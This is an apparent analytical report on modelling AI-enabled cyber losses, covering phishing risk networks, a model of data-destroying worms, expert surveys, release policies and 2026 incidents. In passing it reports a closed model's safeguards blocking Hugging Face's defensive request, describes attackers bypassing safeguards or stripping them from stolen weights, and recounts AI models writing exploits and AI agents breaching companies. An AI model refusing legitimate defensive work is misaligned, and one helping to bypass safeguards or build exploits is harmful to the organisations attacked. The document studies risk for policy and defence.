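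Better defences could reverse the decision. If the chance of a strong filter rose from 80% to 95%, the probability of the intolerable state would fall to about 3%, even with the same AI model. A threshold based only on capability could not reflect this drop in risk.

Jackson and colleagues think society must decide what level of risk is tolerable, and that this cannot be determined by statistics. People who receive phishing emails have not agreed to the risk, while the technology companies and governments that control it may bear little of the harm. Public pressure can take a long time to change safety standards. The researchers want developers, independent evaluators and oversight bodies to decide together when to halt development, restrict a release or spend more on safeguards.

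It also matters who builds the network, because its starting probabilities can determine the result. If the company in the example had set the initial chance of expert-level writing at 15% instead of 30%, the same test result would have left the probability of the intolerable state at about 8%, below the trigger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which the Berkeley and SaferAI teams wrote with others after a workshop, records a proposal that developers build the basic risk models and outside evaluators challenge them with independent information. Workshop participants also warned against letting one organisation both advise a developer and audit it.

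The workshop paper adds that thresholds may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, whereas models of selected scenarios tend to give lower bounds because they leave so much out. A phishing network leaves out other kinds of attack, so an AI model whose estimated risk falls below the threshold might still be intolerable because it helps with ransomware or espionage. Much rougher estimates are enough if the network is only used to rank defences against phishing.

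### Alternatives and limits

Jackson and colleagues considered three other methods. They rejected labels such as "high" and "medium" as too subjective and too coarse to show small changes in AI. Fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, have a fixed structure that is hard to update frequently. They argue that Monte Carlo simulation usually needs historical data to set its ranges.

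The objection to Monte Carlo simulation is the weakest, because SaferAI runs such simulations within a Bayesian network, using ranges supplied by experts. The stronger argument for Bayesian networks is that researchers in other fields with little data have used them to study ecological damage, ship collisions and chains of accidents in industrial plants.

The phishing network would still depend on doubtful inputs. Security companies publish much of the available data, and they may exaggerate threats that their products address. Experts also disagree about how serious the newer threats are. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining varied sources so that no outlier dominates, but this won't help if most of the sources exaggerate.

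The network is also limited because its arrows cannot form a loop. In real phishing, better filters lead criminals to change their emails, and the new emails lead defenders to change their filters. Modellers could represent this cycle with a separate copy of each variable for every month, but they would then have to estimate many more probabilities. They could also keep a simple network and revise it often. Participants at the workshop favoured revising models after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, as well as on fixed dates.

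The finished network would be difficult to check because no data set records which levels of AI risk turned out to be intolerable. The Berkeley researchers suggest several partial tests. Experts could check that the arrows match known attack chains and that no important variable is missing, and evaluators could compare the network's results with those of simulated attacks. Researchers could also test whether the network, given only earlier information, would have predicted later incidents, such as a 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. One incident can't show whether a forecast of 10% was right, so this test would need many comparable incidents.

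## A model of AI-enabled computer worms

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next, so a single release can damage hundreds of thousands of computers, including many that the attacker never chose. A criminal who sends phishing emails, by contrast, has to deceive each victim separately. Halstead and Righetti estimate how much more damage worms would do if AI enabled many more people to build powerful ones. They consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, and count only economic losses.

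### Why model worms

SaferAI favoured attacks that happen often. Data-damaging worms are rare, but two of them, WannaCry and NotPetya, may be the costliest cyberattacks ever.

In May 2017, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a worm that encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. The worm checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped encrypting files if it did. A security researcher then noticed this and registered the address for a small fee, which prevented most of the further damage. The attackers' accounts received only about $250,000.

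Russian hackers released NotPetya six weeks later to damage Ukraine. It entered through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used and encrypted data irreversibly. About three-quarters of the roughly 670,000 infected computers were in Ukraine. The worm also spread to foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping company Maersk, and to many companies in Russia.

History also suggests that many people would release worms if they could. Halstead and Righetti use researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, including ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000. Most of the worms appeared before 2005, and lone hackers were probably behind many of them. Some hackers wanted money or revenge, and others apparently wanted to show off.

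Microsoft and other companies then improved their defences. In 2004, for example, Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Lone hackers stopped producing major worms, probably because they no longer could. Only four of the 17 worms damaged data, so the record is better evidence that hackers will cause disruption than that they will damage data.

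The third reason for choosing worms is that a lack of one narrow skill seems to hold attackers back, whereas the main obstacle to attacking a power grid is coordination.

### What the two worms cost

The cost of NotPetya is uncertain, although researchers have studied it more carefully than most cyberattacks. Crosignani and others found eight large companies outside Ukraine that reported direct losses, totaling $1.8 billion. They compared the companies' customers with similar firms that had no link to the attack, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The two figures total $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

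The figure may be too high, because sales lost by a customer can go to a competitor, or too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. A rougher calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives a worldwide total of $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the first method and settle on about $10 billion.

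The paper estimates that WannaCry caused between $1 billion and $4 billion in losses. The lower figure is extrapolated from losses in English hospitals. The upper figure is based on the assumption that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, although WannaCry did less damage to the computers it reached.

Both worms could have been much worse. WannaCry could be switched off, NotPetya's makers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine, and Microsoft had already released an update that protected against the flaw both worms used. The report gives four estimates of what a worst-case worm might have cost:

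| Assumption | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| A worm costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP | $408 billion |
| A worm destroys 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Three scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The inputs in the third row multiply to $50 billion, twice the published figure. The first row's upper end is implausible, since defenders would disconnect their systems long before a worm reached every vulnerable computer. Damage also doesn't grow in proportion to infections. A company that has already shut down because a tenth of its computers are infected loses relatively little more when the worm reaches the rest. In the Lloyd's scenarios, a worm infects at most about 73 million computers.

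Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused around $100 billion in damage in 2017. Security has improved since then, and Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit and $10 billion as a rough lower limit for a worm released today.

### Elite exploits as the bottleneck

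An exploit counts as elite in this model if it meets four conditions:

- It infects a computer without the user doing anything.
- It lets the attacker run code on the computer from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's privileges.
- It works on more than 10 million systems.

A worm with such an exploit can spread quickly and do serious damage on each machine it reaches. The report's central claim is that developing the exploit is much harder than everything else involved in making the worm. The best evidence for this comes from an accident that worked like a natural experiment.

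Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly spent nearly a year developing EternalBlue, an elite exploit that the agency had by 2012 and used secretly for at least five years. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published it, along with other stolen NSA tools. The worm WannaCry appeared four weeks later and NotPetya in June, and both used EternalBlue. They are the only major worms since 2009 on Johansmeyer's list. A third worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools but did no damage, and its developer soon withdrew it.

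North Korea and Russia may have been unable to develop such exploits themselves, or they may have had some but saved them for spying, since an exploit loses much of its value once victims discover it. The leaked exploits were about to lose their value anyway, so using them in a worm gave up little. Under either explanation, elite exploits were scarce even for states.

Prices support the same conclusion. Brokers pay millions of dollars for an elite exploit, while the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000. If tens of thousands of lone hackers could write elite exploits, competition would drive the price down. Developing one probably costs between $100,000 and $1 million, which is far more than an OC2 operation's maximum budget of $10,000.

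Halstead and Righetti also used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to search a Google list of previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited. It identified about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025, none of them developed by an amateur or a lone criminal. Nobody outside the project has checked this classification, and the list omits exploits that remain secret. But attacks by criminals and vandals tend to attract attention, so if they had often used elite exploits, someone would probably have noticed.

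The leak is also evidence against the claim. After it, anyone could download EternalBlue, and thousands of lone hackers were presumably willing to cause trouble. Yet only two states launched major destructive worms with it. Even North Korea's worm was full of errors, though one researcher thinks it escaped before it was finished. Making the rest of the worm must therefore take considerable skill, or at least more time than lone hackers had before most users installed the update.

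The report's rough labour estimates also suggest that the EternalBlue exploit was the largest obstacle, but not the only one. If three people worked on EternalBlue for a year, it took 36 person-months, about three times the middle estimate of 12 person-months for the rest of WannaCry, which ranges from 3 to 25. Google DeepMind's cost survey also found that preparing the tools was the most common bottleneck in major attacks.

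A destructive worm may not need an elite exploit. Reviewers of the report suggested that a worm could combine many weaker exploits, spread through popular websites, or use AI to change its own code as it meets new defences. Scientific American reports that researchers have built a prototype AI-powered worm in an isolated virtual environment, and that it does not depend on a single weakness. The model leaves out worms like these, but if they prove practical, AI could make destructive worms easier to build before it can write elite exploits.

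### Capability, willingness and damage

SaferAI's models multiply the number of attackers by how often they attack. That suits ransomware, which happens every day, but major worms appear only a few times in a generation. Halstead and Righetti instead estimate the chance of at least one major worm attack in a year.

They sort attackers into RAND's five classes, OC1 to OC5, and count a whole state as one attacker, however many hacking teams it has. For each class they estimate two things:

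- **Capability** is the chance that an attacker in the class could build a data-damaging worm within a year. It is the chance of developing an elite exploit multiplied by the chance of completing the rest of the work with the exploit in hand.
- **Willingness** is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release such a worm if able to.

The model then combines the classes:

*chance of an attack from one class (p) = capability × willingness*

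*chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄) × (1 − p₅)*

*expected annual loss = chance of at least one attack × damage*

The second line applies the OR rule, which SaferAI uses for alternative techniques, to classes of attacker. Adding the five chances would count some years twice, because two classes might attack in the same year.

The model has few inputs by design. Halstead and Righetti cite research showing that simple forecasting models often do as well as or better than complicated ones, especially when data are scarce. A simple model also lets readers see more easily which assumption produces the result.

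The table shows the authors' own median estimates without further progress in AI. The last column multiplies the three before it.

| Attackers | Estimated number | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Annual chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyists | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| OC2: lone professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
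| OC3: teams of ten | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| OC4: capable states | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| OC5: the most capable states | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

More capable actors are less willing to release a destructive worm. Among a million hobbyists, at least one would almost certainly do so. States have more to lose, because a worm is hard to control and may damage their own companies or allies, as NotPetya did in Russia. They can also use a rare exploit for espionage instead, which other governments largely tolerate. North Korea has made far more from targeted thefts than from WannaCry. Criminal gangs fear drawing attention. The gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers from 2008, never used them for a major attack because the worm had become too conspicuous.

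### From the inputs to an annual loss

The figures for the five classes give:

*1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.00007) × (1 − 0.0008) × (1 − 0.013) × (1 − 0.029) ≈ 4.2%*

The damage is uncertain by more than a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between $10 billion and $150 billion is about $39 billion. Rounded to $40 billion, this gives:

*0.042 × $40 billion ≈ $1.7 billion a year*

This is a simplified version of the published calculation, which uses Monte Carlo simulation.

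The result is close to the historical average. There were two major data-damaging worms between 2009 and 2025, which Halstead and Righetti convert to a chance of about 13% a year and an expected loss of roughly $1 billion. The two figures agree partly by coincidence, because attacks in the simplified calculation are about a third as frequent as they have been historically, but each costs several times the average of WannaCry and NotPetya.

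The model's results depend heavily on the lower limit on damage. WannaCry cost less than $10 billion, so one of the two known attacks falls below the model's range. In another part of the report, the range starts at $1 billion. Using that limit lowers the midpoint to about $12 billion and the expected loss to about $500 million a year.

The model includes only the first major attack in a year because that attack would change the chance of later ones. It might frighten companies into installing updates, as the early worms did, or inspire imitators. Halstead and Righetti say these effects are too hard to model. They add that AI companies' safety policies focus on sudden disasters that could happen before society has time to respond.

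Leaving out later attacks makes little difference when even one attack a year is unlikely. The model is least complete in the most dangerous situation, where AI makes worms easy to build and several could appear in a year. Even if an attack were certain, the expected loss in this example could not exceed $40 billion, whether one worm appeared that year or ten.

### The AI condition

The report's AI scenario, "Elite Exploit Uplift", assumes that a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI models enable 25% of OC2 attackers to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits for them with three months of full-time work. OC2 attackers are moderately skilled hackers working alone. The scenario also assumes that anyone can download the models and that the models have no safeguards. The formula for the added damage does not include any benefit of AI to defenders.

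The condition concerns what people can do with AI rather than a benchmark score. This makes it easier to connect with harm than the Cybench tasks in SaferAI's study, which require researchers to guess how much an AI that solves them would help a criminal. It is also much harder to test, because researchers would have to recruit many hackers for three months and ask them to produce extremely dangerous software.

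How much the condition adds depends on whether AI also helps with the rest of the worm. The report's text does not list the capability values for the AI scenario, but the effect can be illustrated with the baseline figures. If the chance that OC2 attackers can develop an elite exploit rose from 0.1% to 25% and nothing else changed, their capability would be 2% (0.25 × 0.08) and their annual chance of an attack would be 1.7%. The annual chance of an attack from any class would rise from 4.2% to 5.8%, adding about $650 million to the expected annual loss.

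If AI also raises the chance that they can do the rest from 8% to 50%, their annual chance of an attack rises to 10.6%. The overall chance rises to 14.4%, and the added loss is about $4 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti think AI would probably help with both, because both draw on general programming ability. An evaluator who tested only exploit development could miss the skill that accounts for most of the added risk in this example.

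Another problem is that the model treats all attackers in a class as equally capable. A capability of 2% means there is a 2% chance that every OC2 attacker can build a worm and a 98% chance that none can. The AI condition, however, describes a share of hackers. If 2% of the 10,000 or more people in the class could build a worm, there would be hundreds of capable attackers, and the question would be whether any of them was also willing.

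This can change the estimate by about a factor of two. If hackers decide independently, an 85% chance that at least one is willing corresponds to an average of about 1.9 willing hackers. When 2% of hackers are capable, the chance that at least one hacker is both willing and capable is about 3.7%, compared with 1.7% in the model. The model would understate the risk further if hackers who want to release worms are more likely than others to acquire the skill. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate input.

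The full simulation, using estimates from the authors and from the survey, implies that the condition would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack. For each group's estimates, the upper end of the 90% interval is 10 to 100 times the lower end.

### The survey

The survey estimates come from a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 21 people took part, of whom 13 were superforecasters and 8 were cybersecurity experts. In December and January, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts answered again.

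All the experts received a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' estimates to avoid influencing them. Unlike the experts in SaferAI's Delphi study, they could not discuss their answers with each other. Some had commented on drafts of the report, which may have brought their views closer to the authors'.

Respondents in the first wave estimated the overall risk directly. This provides a check on the model, because they could consider anything the formula leaves out. The table shows the median answers for 2026. The two baseline probabilities follow from the published increases.

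| Estimate | Group | Baseline | With the AI condition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more | Experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

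The first two rows broadly agree with the model. A 29-percentage-point increase in the chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion adds at least $2.9 billion to the expected annual loss. The superforecasters' 10-point increase adds at least $1 billion. Both figures are within the model's range of $1 billion to $10 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also converted the baseline probabilities into expected annual losses, assuming each attack causes $10 billion to $100 billion in damage. The experts' answers imply losses of $2.4 billion (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion), and the superforecasters' answers imply $990 million ($110 million to $7.8 billion).

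The estimates of total damage are much higher. Even the baseline figures are about ten times the historical average, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible. Much of the gap may come from extreme cases. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That chance adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected loss. The model excludes such events because it caps damage at $150 billion.

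Respondents may have found it hard to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. But the model's limit is also a judgement, based partly on insurance scenarios from 2019. The finding that risk rises roughly three to five times is probably more reliable than either set of dollar totals, because a respondent who exaggerates extreme losses may do so in estimates both with and without AI.

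### Where the estimates disagree

Experts, superforecasters and the authors agree that the most capable states can develop elite exploits without better AI and that lone hackers can't. They also agree that hobbyists would be willing to release a worm. They disagree mainly about attackers between lone hackers and the most capable states, and about whether states would use worms.

| Willingness | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
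|---|---|---|---|
| OC3: teams of ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| OC4: capable states | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| OC5: the most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Halstead and Righetti express low confidence in their three estimates of willingness, yet their 90% intervals are narrow: 2% to 5% for OC3 and OC4, and 1% to 5% for OC5. Five of the six survey medians in the table lie above these intervals, most of them far above. Halstead and Righetti moved their estimates towards the survey answers for the capabilities of OC3 attackers and the exploit skills of OC4 attackers, where evidence was also thin. For willingness, they preferred their own reading of the historical record.

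Multiplying each group's median estimates shows how much this matters. These are baseline figures, before the AI condition:

| Annual chance of an attack | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | 0.007% | 0% | 0.03% |
| OC3 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| OC4 | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| OC5 | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one attack | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

The experts' figures imply a major worm attack about every two and a half years, mostly by the strongest states. That is hard to believe, given that there were two such attacks between 2009 and 2025. The superforecasters' figures imply one about every four years, with states like North Korea and criminal teams as the likeliest sources. Multiplying medians doesn't give the median of the product, and the expert figures come from only four people. Still, the same survey's direct estimates for an attack costing at least $10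 billion were only 12% and 5%. The model's figures may include smaller attacks, which could explain some of the gap. Respondents may also have found it hard to judge willingness separately from other obstacles to an attack.

People within each group also disagreed. Some experts gave OC4 attackers a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others put it above 50%. More public research may not settle these questions, because states keep many of their exploits secret, along with some of their reasons for restraint.

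Defence priorities depend on which attackers are responsible for the added risk. Restricting access to an AI model could prevent much of the risk if it comes from lone hackers. States that already have elite exploits gain less from AI's ability to write them, and diplomacy or faster updates may matter more if the risk comes from those states. The survey also asked how different release policies would affect the risk.

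### Claude Mythos and the forecast dates

In mid-2025, the median expert expected the AI condition to be met in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the report's summary. The main text gives 2032 and 2030. At the time, AI models were becoming good at finding flaws but were still poor at exploiting them.

AI models quickly became better at writing exploits in 2026. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test version without some of the browser's usual protections. With the same flaws, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. It also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the update that fixed the flaw. This speed gives users less time to install an update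 before attackers can exploit the flaws it reveals.

In a test on FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, Mythos Preview found a way to take full control of a machine remotely, without any action by a user. The exploit meets three of the four conditions for an elite exploit, but too few computers run FreeBSD to meet the fourth. On Windows, which is widely used, Mythos Preview found eight ways to turn limited access into full control, but an attacker would need to get in first. None of the exploits that Halstead and Righetti describe meets all four conditions.

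Expert teams with large computing budgets obtained these results, whereas the AI condition concerns a hacker working alone. That difference may be smaller than it seems because Mythos Preview did much of the work without human help, but computing costs could still be an obstacle for someone with an OC2 budget.

The worm model also leaves out access to AI systems. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to about 150 vetted organisations that work on defence. It later released Fable, a version with strong cyber safeguards, to the public. A US export-control order led to Fable's suspension in June 2026, and access returned on 1 July.

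Halstead and Righetti judged in July 2026 that the condition had not been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available. They could not rule out that a freely downloadable model with the same ability and no safeguards would meet it. They had no data from trials with moderately skilled hackers, so they could not tell whether 2%, 25% or more of such hackers would succeed. More powerful models behind the same restrictions would not by themselves change the judgement.

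The dates of 2029 and 2031 now look too late. If models that anyone can download keep trailing the best restricted ones by months rather than years, lack of access could stop limiting attackers well before 2029. The 2026 damage estimates would then need revising too, because respondents made them for a scenario in which attackers suddenly gained this ability and defenders had not spent months using similar models to find and fix flaws.

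## How access, safeguards and defence change the estimates

In SaferAI's dollar estimates, Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario has complete access to the AI model's dangerous capabilities. They assume this because attackers may get past the safeguards on a closed model or modify an open-weight one, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. They also leave out new defences, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimated losses.

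### The share of attackers with access

An access factor would relax the first assumption. In its simplest form it is the share of attackers who can use the model's dangerous capabilities:

*expected loss = baseline loss + access share × (loss with full access − baseline loss)*

Suppose 100 gangs each cause $1 million of damage a year, and AI would triple the damage each gang causes. The total loss is $100 million without AI and $300 million if every gang has it. If safeguards keep AI from 80 of the gangs, the loss is $140 million, so the safeguards prevent 80% of the added damage. In SaferAI's small-firm ransomware scenario, using the most likely values, a model that solves every benchmark task raises the loss from $104 million to about $590 million. By the same calculation, if only 25% of attackers had access to that model, the loss would be about $225 million.

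The formula assumes that the attackers who get access are typical, but skilled groups are more likely to get past safeguards. Suppose the 20 gangs with access each caused $3 million of damage without AI, and the other 80 only $500,000 each. The baseline is still $100 million, but the loss with AI is $220 million. The safeguards still block access for 80% of the gangs but prevent only 40% of the added damage.

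Access can also vary by attack stage. A model might refuse to write an exploit but still help an attacker research a company's staff, because that request looks harmless. A more careful calculation would use a separate access share for each stage.

### Two release policies

In the first wave of their worm survey, Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents how two release policies for an AI model would change the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion, compared with an open-weight release without safeguards. In each case, the model could help moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits.

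Under the first policy, people can use the model only through the developer's own service. The developer trains the model to refuse requests to find or exploit flaws, and protects its weights well enough to stop most lone hackers from stealing them. Five testers working full time for a week can't find a general way around the safeguards, but ten testers working for two months can. The developer aims to block any such workaround within two weeks.

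The second policy gives defenders a four-month head start. During that time, the public version has the same safeguards, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers use a version without them to find and fix flaws. The developer then releases the weights without safeguards.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk. Halstead and Righetti show the size of the reductions only in a chart. They report that respondents disagreed strongly, with some expecting little effect, and that there was no clear consensus on which policy would work best.

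Other answers in the survey suggest that the first policy could remove only part of the risk. The median expert gave a 41% chance of such an attack under open release and about 12% without the AI advance. Safeguards that kept out every attacker would still leave that 12% chance, which is about 29% of the open-release risk. On the superforecasters' figures, about a third would remain. Giving defenders a head start could in principle reduce the risk further, because they would also fix flaws that attackers can already exploit without AI.

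Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly hobbyists and lone hackers. The developer could look for suspicious patterns of use, but would struggle to tell criminals from legitimate security researchers. Many respondents worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Unskilled attackers could then benefit from the model without access to it, which the simple access factor would not account for.

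Respondents often thought the four-month head start was too short for defenders, who have a great deal of software to protect and may find so many flaws that they struggle to decide which to fix first. Some argued that the eventual open release would cancel the benefit, because attackers could then use the model indefinitely.

The survey probably made the first policy look more durable than it would be. Respondents had to assume that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than the best one of August 2024. By 2026 several open-weight models were much better, so an attacker refused by a closed model could switch to one of them.

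### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The best policy depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which Halstead and Righetti consider uncertain. AI can help both sides find flaws. It also helps attackers write exploits faster and software companies write fixes faster. It does less to help users install those fixes sooner.

Suppose that after a company releases a fix, half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it every ten days. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, about 12% of the computers are still vulnerable when it is ready. If AI cuts the writing time to one day, 93% are still vulnerable. At that rate of installation, 90% of computers would be protected in about a month, within the two weeks to three months that Halstead and Righetti consider plausible for widely used software. They expect better AI to increase the risk from worms during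 roughly this period.

The longer-term effect is less clear. Software companies can use AI to remove flaws before they release a product, an advantage attackers don't have. Apple and Google release new operating systems about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti think defenders might begin to benefit 6 to 12 months after new AI tools appear. The effect also depends on how many flaws AI keeps finding in older software, and on whether attackers and defenders find the same ones. If they do, each fix is more likely to make an attacker's exploit useless.

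Researchers usually say that a technology favours attack if it lowers the attacker's cost of success relative to the defender's spending. This ratio alone does not determine the number of attacks. AI could favour attack by this definition and still reduce the risk if it made worms cheaper only for states that did not want to release them, while also helping companies fix flaws.

Two surveys about cybersecurity in general found that experts expect AI to help attackers more than defenders at first. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts expect this advantage to persist but gradually shrink. In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% of respondents said AI was helping attackers more in the near term. More than 80% thought it very likely that AI would improve every defensive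 capability the survey covered.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of policy depends on defence. Suppose attacks cost $100 million a year without AI and $300 million when all attackers have it. Safeguards still let half the attackers use AI and give defenders no benefit. After four months of work, defenders with unrestricted access stop either 25% or 40% of the damage.

| Policy | 25% stopped: year 1 | 25% stopped: year 2 | 40% stopped: year 1 | 40% stopped: year 2 |
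|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | $250 million | $225 million | $220 million | $180 million |
| Closed with safeguards | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Four-month head start | $217 million | $225 million | $187 million | $180 million |

If defenders can stop only 25% of the damage, the closed model is best in both years. If they can stop 40%, the head start is best in the first year. In the second year, the head start and open release do equally well, and both do better than the closed model. The comparison unrealistically assumes that no rival open-weight model appears for two years.

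### Restricted release in 2026

In 2026 developers restricted access to some of their strongest models, much like the first four months of the head-start policy. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt describe two of these restricted-access programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, as important but limited in scope. They want the US government to expand this kind of access for defenders.

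Surnow reports in *Who Pays?* that only about 50 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos for the first two months, though Halstead and Righetti give a higher figure. Anthropic then expanded the group to about 200, mostly large multinational companies. Surnow expects small firms to suffer most, because they have weaker defences and are unlikely to get the best models. She suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan small firms' systems for flaws without giving the firms direct access to the model.

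Early results support the survey respondents' doubts about a short head start. Surnow reports that large technology companies found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of Mythos's release. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that by 22 May, maintainers of the affected software had fixed only 75 of the flaws reported to them. Several asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. The two figures may cover different sets of flaws, so they cannot be used to calculate a repair rate.

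Installing the fixes can take even longer. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey about critical infrastructure control systems, in which only 15% of organisations installed updates at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about interrupting operations. A defender in SaferAI's utility scenarios might therefore benefit from the same AI model much later than a software company would.

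Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first asked a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help fend off the attack.

### How far open-weight models trail

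Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude models depends on the type of test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on tests of individual skills, but on simulated networks it matched only the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Neither type of test included active defenders.

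Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The British and American agencies still judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network.

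Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives another measure of the gap. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any task in the company's CyScenarioBench test. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved its first a few months later. The best closed models were still clearly more reliable at completing long operations.

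Suppose safeguards limit access to 10% of attackers until an equally capable open-weight model appears, after which everyone has access. If the gap is four months, an average of 70% of attackers have access over the first year. If it is seven months, the average is 47.5%. Restricting the closed model therefore prevents between 30% and 53% of the added loss in the first year and none after that, unless defenders have used the delay to fix flaws.

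Halstead and Righetti use similar reasoning to suggest that companies setting capability thresholds should consider only the harm expected in the first 6 to 12 months, because attackers can later switch to an unprotected model. That switch could take longer for the most capable models. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the large jumps in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

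Open-weight models may also be cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less capable on this test. Lower prices could lead each attacker to make more attempts, even if the chance of success per attempt stays the same.

### What incident data can test so far

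In August 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicted a dramatic increase in attacks on organisations that spend little on security because they assume nobody will target them. Incident data from 2026 can't yet confirm or refute this prediction or any of the models' dollar estimates, because there are no full annual totals and the available reports mostly describe individual cases.

In one such case, described by Forlini, a hacker directed AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks from late September. The agents broke into about 100 companies at a total cost of about $5,000, or $50 per company. SaferAI's language-model estimators estimated that a ten-person ransomware gang would most likely make 250 attempts a year, even with an AI model that solved every benchmark task. SaferAI defines an attempt more narrowly, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but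 the case suggests that the estimators may have underestimated how many attacks one group can attempt.

The case is weaker evidence about losses, because many of the break-ins may have caused little damage. More use of AI by attackers also does not necessarily increase total damage. If half of all ransomware gangs started using AI to do the same work with fewer people, the share of attacks involving AI would rise from zero to 50% while losses stayed the same.

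To test a prediction about losses, researchers would have to compare total damage with the damage that would have occurred without AI. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments and other costs can vary greatly from year to year, and that victims do not always disclose attacks. A rise in reported losses in 2026 could therefore reflect one unusually large theft or better reporting, and effective policing could hide an increase caused by AI.
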